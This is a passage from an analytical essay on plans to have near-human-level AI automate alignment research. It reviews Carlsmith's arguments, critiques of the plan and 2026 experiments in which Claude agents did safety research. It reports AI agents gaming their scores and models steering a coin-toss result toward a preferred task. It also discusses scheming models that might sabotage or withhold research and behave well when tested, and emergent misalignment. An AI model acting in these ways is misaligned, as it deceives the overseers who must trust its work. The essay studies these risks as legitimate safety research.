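Anthropic has described parts of the plan. Carlsmith points to an account of the company's strategy by Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, with a section on "making the AI do our homework". *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published by Anthropic, noted that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors and asked whether they could help alignment researchers as much. In August 2026, after experiments in which AI agents tried to correct alignment failures, Anthropic said that automating the alignment part of post-training could soon become practical. In October, it reported that its safety roadmap also covers automated systems that look for weaknesses in its safeguards and assess its models' alignment. These statements concern particular kinds of alignment work and don't commit the company to handing over all alignment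 research.

Google DeepMind's position is less clear. *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), an interview with a co-author of the company's 2025 safety approach, discusses the approach's assumptions, including that AI ability will not stop at human level, that progress will be roughly continuous, and that it may accelerate. Continuous progress would help the plan, because methods that work on one system would probably still work on a slightly stronger one. Accelerating progress would leave less time to use each system. But a company could accept all of these assumptions without planning to have AI do its alignment research.

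### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith describes the problem with a simplified model. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI system it has built so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it knows how to build and use safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range all the way to superintelligence. To do this, it has to extend the range through alignment research, judge accurately where the range ends, and hold back from building systems beyond it.

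Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build each new generation of models, and its safety researchers take 18 months to learn how to make that generation safe. The developer then has to hold back each generation for six months. If AIs speed up both kinds of work tenfold, the times fall to 1.2 and 1.8 months, and the wait to about 18 days. If they speed up only the work on capabilities, the wait grows to almost 17 months. Competition would make a wait that long very hard to accept, which is why Carlsmith considers automating alignment research so important. An 18-day wait is easier to accept, but it gives people little time to notice mistakes.

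Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. For example, ability has many dimensions and safety is a matter of degree. Several developers also work at once, so one company can stay within its range while another exceeds its own.

The plan has four requirements. AI systems must become good enough at research while they are still near human level. Developers must be able to rely on them safely at that level. People, with help from AI if necessary, must be able to tell whether the research is good. And there must be enough time to use the systems before anyone builds much stronger ones.

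### Good enough at research and safe to rely on

In 2022, OpenAI argued that an AI system doing alignment research would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. It expected such a system to be easier to align than a general one or one much smarter than people. It also argued that the system wouldn't need unrestricted internet access, because many of the tasks involve only language or code.

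Carlsmith expects AI to reach this level of ability before it can escape human control. He reasons that an AI capable of taking over could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so somebody would probably have an AI that can do such research for at least a while before any AI could take over. But that period might be short. A capable model might also do alignment research poorly because developers had not adapted it to the task. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent research to train on and few experts to give feedback.

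Even near-human-level AI poses safety problems. In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged as a limitation of the plan that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned. If so, developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before AI could help them with it.

Carlsmith is most concerned here about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers to gain power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or withhold its best work, and it might do so only on alignment while working honestly on capabilities. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He argues that if the first systems able to do expert-level research are built in much the same way, they may not scheme either. Developers could also give each system limited, short-term tasks, because a system without long-term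 goals has less reason to scheme.

Some people think this plan would fail because doing serious science makes an AI dangerous. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks that an AI able to do research at his level would start to reflect on itself and become dangerous. Nate Soares, who shares this concern, broadly endorses the view that good researchers keep asking what they are trying to achieve, and that an AI asking this might change its aims. Carlsmith replies that this view implies strong predictions about how much science we can get from AI systems that do not scheme. We will be able to check those predictions against future systems.

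If the systems would scheme by default, developers could try to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, they could get research from systems they suspect of scheming while preventing them from doing harm in other ways. Carlsmith says this should scare us and that we should first look for another plan. It could work only for research that people can check very thoroughly, and he would use it only until developers learned to rule out scheming.

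### The client who cannot judge the work

Even an honest and capable AI researcher is of little use if people can't recognise good work. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that this is the main obstacle to the plan. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert never manages to explain that nobody could draw them. Wentworth says that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They wouldn't know what they needed, what to ask for, or whether their request made sense.

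In Wentworth's example, a language model has proposed a plan, and someone asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome. The model writes the kind of text that usually follows such a question. Colleagues look inside the network, correctly find that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and conclude that they can trust the answer. They miss that the answer has no connection to whether the plan would work. Wentworth guesses that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to AI. But he expects subtler versions to be the default when people outsource work they understand very poorly.

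People who know little about a field also can't reliably tell its real experts from confident amateurs, so they may hire the wrong person. With AI, they may prompt or train the model to behave like the wrong sort of researcher. If they reward work that looks expert to them, training will reinforce that work even if it isn't good research.

Developers normally improve a product by finding and fixing problems, but Wentworth's client doesn't notice the problems. A better interface might help, for instance by reminding users that the model's words may not match reality, but its designers would need the same expertise to know which mistakes to guard against. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to learn as much as possible about how to align systems smarter than people. Even partial understanding should help, because a client who knows more will catch more errors.

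A reviewer of the post replied that it is usually easier to judge an idea than to come up with it. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false, debate would not help good ideas spread, and even a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone. OpenAI relied on the same principle in 2022 when it wrote that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce, especially with AI assistance. Developers could also train the AI to explain its answers as clearly as possible to its particular audience.

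The reviewer saw problems with this too. A model that gave honest explanations on the training questions might not do so in alignment research, where people can't check them. And a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice on alignment and get reckless advice. The reviewer thought outsourcing could still be useful if the company moved one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal, and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

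The reply makes the plan plausible, but it doesn't fully answer Wentworth. People may find it easier to judge research than to produce it and still not judge it well enough. Suppose an AI writes 100 proposals, of which one is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones. They would accept about six proposals, and on average only about 15% of those would be sound. If half the proposals were sound, the same reviewers would accept about 48, and about 95% of those would be sound. How far people can trust a favourable review therefore depends partly on how good the AI's work usually is.

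### Evaluating the research and evaluating the researcher

Carlsmith makes a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, we could study the physics or ask whether its authors are competent and honest, and people usually do some of both.

This weakens a common argument for the plan. The argument is that if people could ever solve alignment themselves, they must be able to recognise good alignment research, so they could recognise it from an AI too. Carlsmith points out that when we read a colleague's work, we often have good reason to think they were trying to get things right. We may know much less about the AI's process, so we'd have to examine its output more carefully.

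People also disagree about which human alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky considers both of them honest, and thinks people would be even worse at judging AI systems that might be lying. The long disagreement is evidence that arguments about alignment are hard to judge, though it was mostly about predictions nobody could yet test.

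Evaluation can fail even if the AI isn't scheming. The AI may tell reviewers what they want to hear, or cheat, for example by getting around the unit tests its code is supposed to pass. Reviewers may also not know what to think of a piece of work.

In what researchers call scalable oversight, AI systems help people evaluate outputs. For example, people can divide a large review into smaller ones, or listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. They can also train a model to imitate a slow, careful review process and repeat it faster. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can make up for every gap in people's understanding. A large team of ordinary crowdworkers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, even if each got a small part of it and heard AI systems debate the rest. In a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, dividing up programming tasks was less efficient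 than giving them to one person.

However, the plan's demands are less extreme. Its first AI researchers would be about as good as human experts, so experts would review work at roughly their own level. This is a strong reason to use such systems before much more capable ones arrive.

To evaluate the process, researchers need to know how an AI behaves on work they can't check. They can study how its behaviour carries over from easily checked tasks to harder ones, and examine what happens inside the network. An AI that imitated a trusted expert closely enough might also earn some of the trust people place in that expert, but nobody knows whether any expert has written enough to train it on. A scheming AI could undermine much of this evidence by behaving well whenever it thought somebody was testing it. Developers who rely on knowledge of the process therefore have to rule out scheming first.

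### Empirical and conceptual research

How well people can check alignment research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks checking is easiest when the goal is a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Empirical research requires judgement about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But researchers can run another experiment to settle a disagreement, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating this kind of work in physics and biology. He counts much of alignment research as empirical, including work on interpreting a network's internals.

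In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people can only think about an argument and debate it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting work this way, and their disagreements can last for generations. Carlsmith says conceptual research in alignment includes work on overall strategies, threats nobody can test yet, and attempts to define concepts such as agency. He gives Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach as one example.

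Research that can be tested isn't conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, even if it takes deep thought. Einstein's theory of relativity changed basic concepts of space and time, but astronomers and physicists could test its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual, as early proposals to have AI systems debate each other did once models were good enough to try them.

Carlsmith therefore suggests automating empirical research first. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on the methods people would use to check conceptual work. They might, for example, insert known mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure how often reviewers find them with different kinds of AI help. Such tests would be informative, but they can't include mistakes nobody has thought of, and those may be the ones that matter most in alignment.

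Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He expects such advances to matter later, on the way to superintelligence. Some critics think they matter from the start, because a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its builders understood minds and values extremely well. Carlsmith answers that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research they could test. But engineers could try again after an early rocket failed, and people might not get another try after building a misaligned superintelligence.

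### Time, and how companies would use it

A company could meet the other requirements and still run out of time. Carlsmith thinks rushing through the alignment research while AI ability was rising fast would be extremely dangerous, and that slowing development remains very important even if the research is automated. He also allows that research at the level of the best human experts may not be enough, however much of it is done. In that case, people would have to avoid building superintelligence or find another source of better research, such as enhanced human researchers. Evidence from the automated research could still help persuade developers to stop.

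The process can be fast with people still involved. In Carlsmith's account, AIs could do research continuously while people reviewed the results and stepped in only when they found a problem. This saves time only if reviewers find serious problems before later work depends on the flawed results.

Companies also have to choose to use their automated researchers for alignment. The same system could design better training algorithms, which would bring in revenue sooner and help the company stay ahead of its competitors. Progress on capabilities is also easier to measure, so managers could more easily justify spending compute on it. Carlsmith lists a shortage of compute, money and staff as one way the plan could fail even after a company has built a trustworthy AI researcher.

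Companies have commercial reasons to do some of the necessary work. They want AI that doesn't flatter its users or cheat on coding tasks, and they want AI to do research in medicine and other sciences. So they will spend money on evaluating research, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. But companies may automate AI development before they automate other sciences, and then the methods could come too late. Companies also have less commercial reason to learn how to evaluate conceptual research on systems that don't exist yet.

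OpenAI made an unusually specific commitment in 2023, promising 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" over four years. If its total compute then grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total. More recently, OpenAI has acknowledged that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are hard to escape. It wants an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when alignment needs time to catch up.

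## What AI systems have achieved as alignment researchers

Carlsmith suggested automating empirical alignment research first, and Anthropic tried this in two studies in 2026. In both, teams of Claude agents scored higher than human researchers on problems with a numerical measure of success. Agents did much worse when other researchers gave them open questions and had experts judge the answers.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

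People may one day have to supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, imitates this situation with existing models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model might copy the weak model's mistakes, but ideally it would infer the task from the labels and then use its own greater ability to do it.

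The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this works:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Those two PGRs are the main results of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026). Wen had also led the work on internal coherence maximisation. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on held-out data.

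The team then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings and code. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

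The agents' methods included these:

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Find a direction in the student's internal activity that seems to track the right answer, give more weight to labels that agree with it, then adjust the student until its choice no longer depends on the order of the two responses | 0.93 |
| Estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, and combine its labels with the untrained student's own opinion | 0.78 |
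| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of them | 0.75 |
| Train first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Soften the labels that the student learned least from in a trial run | 0.62 |

Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, though they described the third one in the table as alien. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports the claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, at least when evaluators can use a score to choose which methods to read.

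The comparison with people favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also spent about seven times as many hours on the problem, if the two researchers worked eight hours a day, for a total of 112 hours. And because the agents could submit as many predictions as they wanted, they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, so 0.97 is probably too high.

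The better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematics answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was twice the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

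A trial at production scale failed. The team applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure, and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes a different one, which combines the teacher's labels with the student's opinion and had reached only 0.78. The untrained Sonnet model's opinions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions in too simple a way, since the model had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

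The agents did much better when they were given different starting suggestions. Without these, they soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was only about three times the human PGR. Giving them a fixed workflow also hurt their results, because they could no longer test an idea using little compute before committing to a full training run.

Anthropic chose the problem partly because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with one objective measure of success. The company also hopes for a weak-to-strong method that works across many domains. Developers could use such a method, with people as the weak teachers, to train AI researchers to judge work that has no objective score. The coding and production results suggest that the methods found so far are not general enough for this.

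PGR measures how much of the student's existing ability a training method brings out, so Claude's task in the study was to find better ways to elicit what a small Qwen model could already do. We can't tell from Claude's success whether its own ability to do research came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of training small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to behave better in one of ten areas. These were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

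For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing its results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the agent's code against the rules, which forbade using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model.

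The score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed. On each of three to five benchmarks, this is

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and the overall result is the geometric mean. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks therefore scores 40%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. This rewards changes in general behaviour over tricks that work on a single test. When the researchers had agents optimise only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on another and −12% on a third.

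Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped on Petri, an automated audit in which AI models invent scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and then grade what happens.

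The audits also suggest that the agents gained little from the last part of their search. On deception, where Petri scores run from 1 to 10 and lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middling method. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited just four methods for each of these two failures.

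The agents' fixes may also have side effects. A method counted as valid only if it caused no statistically clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but the tests were too small to detect an instruction-following drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

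Agents in both studies sometimes tried to game the score, so people had to check the methods and retest them on new data.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Contributors had up to eight hours to write each proposal, which the study team then implemented, training the model three times. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

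Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' winning methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But this compares the best of many agent methods with the average of a few human ones. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. If an agent's method damaged the model's general abilities, the agent could fix it in the next round, but a human idea with the same flaw scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

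The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed in score only through random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The held-out tests show that the gains are not just luck of this kind, but not how people would have done with 150 tries. People at AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

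The humans and the AI agents sometimes had similar ideas. The best human method for reducing deception trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' best method did the same, but added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to confirm the true statements, so it could not learn simply to contradict whatever the prompt said.

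Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. Five agents with five different human ideas began with more variety than five agents that shared one, but the difference in variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems reasonable for this kind of problem, although people had already chosen the failures, built the benchmarks and written the literature that the agents read.

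In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. This experiment is closer than anything else in the two studies to the work AI would do under safety plans. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

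### Open-ended questions

Much of alignment research has no leaderboard. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment. The other concerned how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and their graders had spent months on the same questions.

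The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days to write a paper worth publishing, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experiments bizarre. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

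The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers said the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU work. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the engineering to go wrong. But the agents had trouble interpreting results. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

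The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback didn't help much. One reviewer was a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper. It did not recommend acceptance in any round, and it found many of the flaws that human experts later pointed out. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer.

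Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same problems. Two questions are still a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Such bias may have lowered the scores, but the papers got only 1 or 2 out of 6, so unbiased graders would probably still have rejected them.

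An earlier test had a similar result. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to produce a machine learning paper automatically. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth passed review at an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. One recurring problem was a bias towards defaults from the training data.

### What the companies measure

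OpenAI and Anthropic have much more data on AI doing research, but they collect and interpret it themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because agents were solving the problems.

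The agents still needed a lot of human guidance. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and an AI classifier decided which had succeeded. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by 2028 that, according to Fortune, would set its own research questions.

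In an R&D Automation Index published the same month, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate work like their own, the estimated shares would be too high. The increase would also be overstated only if the bias became stronger or affected some kinds of work more than others.

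METR (2026) also criticised earlier figures from Anthropic. Its review of the company's February risk report found that the survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the same division that the outside tests had found. Models reproduced about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later, but large gaps remained in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

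### A score and many attempts

Opus 4.8 did the successful work on the ten alignment failures and also wrote the two rejected papers. The model was the same, so the difference in results must come from the tasks and the conditions.

An unreliable researcher is useful if its good proposals can be identified by a score. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of proposing a good method on each try. Its first proposal usually won't be good, but 150 proposals have about a 99% chance of including at least one good method, which can then be found by its score. Anthropic's agents worked in roughly these conditions, and they could also learn from each result.

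Kirgis and colleagues had only one finished paper per question to grade. In the terms used for base models, they measured something like pass@1, while Anthropic measured the best of about 150. If an agent could write an acceptable paper once in 50 attempts, two attempts would both fail 96% of the time. Nobody knows how good the best of 150 papers would be, because an expert would need days to grade each one. On such questions, the time needed for grading limits AI researchers' ability to select good work as well as to produce it.

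Tasks with scores tend to be easier for AI in other ways too. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa predicted that AI would first automate research tasks that are easy to check, are well specified, give quick feedback, have plenty of training data and draw on few fields. He expected AI to take much longer to automate turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. The results since then fit his prediction, though he is not a neutral observer, since he later graded the personas paper. Because these properties usually accompany scores, the studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the scores themselves.

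### Why the results fit both elicitation and creation

If reinforcement learning mainly elicits abilities from pretraining, we would expect agents to be good at research that people have often written about, and to do better when they can try many times. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of methods. But agents could also find less obvious methods when Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods were then more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

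The failures in open-ended research also make sense on this view. As a reviewer, the model could identify many of the flaws in its papers, but it didn't act on them as the author. It seems to have the ability but use it unreliably. A paper also depends on a long series of such judgements, with no score to show which ones are bad, so moderate unreliability in each would be enough to ruin most papers.

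We would expect much the same results if reinforcement learning creates new skills. Developers can grade code and measure whether an experiment raised a benchmark score, so reinforcement learning could have built new skills at these tasks. They have no comparable check on whether a question is worth asking or whether a failed test justifies giving up a hypothesis. Training would then have had little chance to create good judgement, and agents would do well at engineering and badly at directing research. Recognising a flaw in an experiment may also take less skill than designing an experiment without it, so agents that can do the first may still lack the ability to do the second.

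The evidence on novelty doesn't separate the two either, because the AI judges compared the agents' ideas with published research, not with what Opus 4.8's base model would propose in many attempts. Anthropic could make that comparison with the same kind of step-by-step test as for the Lean proofs. It could cut off the record of a project at the point where the agent abandoned a promising hypothesis, then sample the next decision several hundred times from the model before and after reinforcement learning. Experts would have to decide which proposals were sound, but they could judge one decision far more quickly than a whole paper.

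## Whether the plan holds if reinforcement learning elicits, and if it creates

The agents' results as alignment researchers fit both views of reinforcement learning, but the plan to hand alignment research to near-human-level AI may work better under one view than the other. The plan requires AI systems that are good enough at research and safe to rely on, people who can tell whether the work is good, and enough time to use it. Whether an ability comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning could affect each of these requirements. Researchers have debated some of these possible effects, while others are inferences that no experiment has tested.

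### Research ability drawn from human text

If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the plan works only if that model can take every kind of step that alignment research requires. The strongest argument for the plan is that the base model probably can, at least in empirical work, because pretraining text includes papers, code, peer reviews and long technical arguments. It only has to get each step right some of the time, because training can then make the steps reliable enough for a whole project. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested may have mainly lacked reliability, which elicitation can supply.

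The counterargument is that written research leaves out most of the process. Papers rarely record which ideas researchers dropped or why they continued a failing experiment. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes this point more strongly in the discussion of his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He imagines a language model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks the model would learn category theory and beginners' usual misconceptions about it, but not how people come to understand a new subject.

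Byrnes also imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of simulated years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. He thinks models of today's kind could not do the same, because something has to decide which new ideas to keep, and errors would pile up unless that choice depended on results. A commenter objected that a very good imitation of people would also imitate how they invent things, and added that people who could remember only an hour at a time might still invent things by taking obsessive notes.

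The plan is less demanding than the sealed world. Because people would review the work regularly and experiments would eliminate many bad ideas, much of the selection could happen outside the model. This is an inference, and it holds better for empirical than for conceptual research.

If alignment depends on an idea that nobody has written down, the idea may be too rare for training ever to sample. Even if training does sample it, reinforcement learning could fail to strengthen it, because checking proposals can be slow and unreliable. Suppose the base model proposes the idea once in 10,000 attempts. A program that checked one proposal a second would finish in under three hours. An expert who needed an hour for each would take about five working years, and an expert who wrongly accepted 5% of bad proposals would accept about 500 of them. But many new ideas are unusual combinations of familiar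 ones, and Carlsmith doesn't expect the first trustworthy AI researcher to require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. If researchers also ran the test on a base model, with many attempts at each decision, they could estimate how much research judgement came from pretraining.

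### Motives drawn from human characters

If abilities come mostly from pretraining, motives may too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work, drawing on research at Anthropic and elsewhere. To predict text well, a model has to represent the people and fictional characters in it, or personas. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant, and its traits explain much of what an AI assistant does.

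Their account explains emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests may start expressing a desire to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about the sort of character who would write it, and somebody who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Researchers have also found a feature inside GPT-4o that strengthens or weakens the misaligned behaviour, and that is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

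The less a model learns during reinforcement learning, the more completely Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain its behaviour. This would help the plan, because dangerous motives would be familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment. Researchers could study how the network represents deception in human text and look for the same activity in an AI that does research. Developers could also add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining made the assistant behave better.

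Familiar motives can still be dangerous. Human characters lie and sabotage, and many fictional AI systems do worse. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Even if reinforcement learning only elicits behaviours the base model already has, that doesn't determine which ones it will strengthen. If it can make a rare correct answer dependable, it could do the same for a deceptive answer that the base model gives only occasionally. This is an inference from how the training works, and it implies that a model could come to scheme reliably without learning anything new.

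Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network could have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. Between these extremes, it could have a simple mechanism for choosing personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to look for the persona that held each user's attention, and so pursue a goal that none of the personas had.

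One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect more than its own words. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss that would decide the model's next task. In 88% of cases, the model continued with the result that led to a task it preferred, and in 1% with the other result. Across many variants, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how far personas explain behaviour. They expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals unconnected to any persona. However, they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

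*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, accepts the persona account but argues that it will probably fail for superintelligence. The training text contains no real superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate how a kind one behaves. Heavy use of RLVR would also change the character in ways that human learning would not. One reader replied that motives strengthened early in training would mostly persist as the model became more capable. Another suggested aiming for trustworthy human-level safety researchers instead. That suggestion is a good argument for the plan because text contains many examples of people at that level, but the plan must eventually produce an aligned system more capable than they are.

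### More time, or a sudden jump

Under elicitation, each large advance requires a better base model, so slower progress in pretraining would give people longer to use each generation of AI researchers. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who doubts the plan, has said he might change his mind if people had more than 24 months with models that matched human researchers and did not improve further. A slowdown like the one Nesov describes could provide such a period, but only if it began after AI had reached that level.

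Abilities that current training elicits poorly could also emerge suddenly. As Kwa's example shows, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. A better training algorithm might produce that gain without any new pretraining, and AI agents might help to find such an algorithm, since Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment already automated research into elicitation. A company that expected to spend a year with a near-human-level researcher could have a much stronger one after a few weeks.

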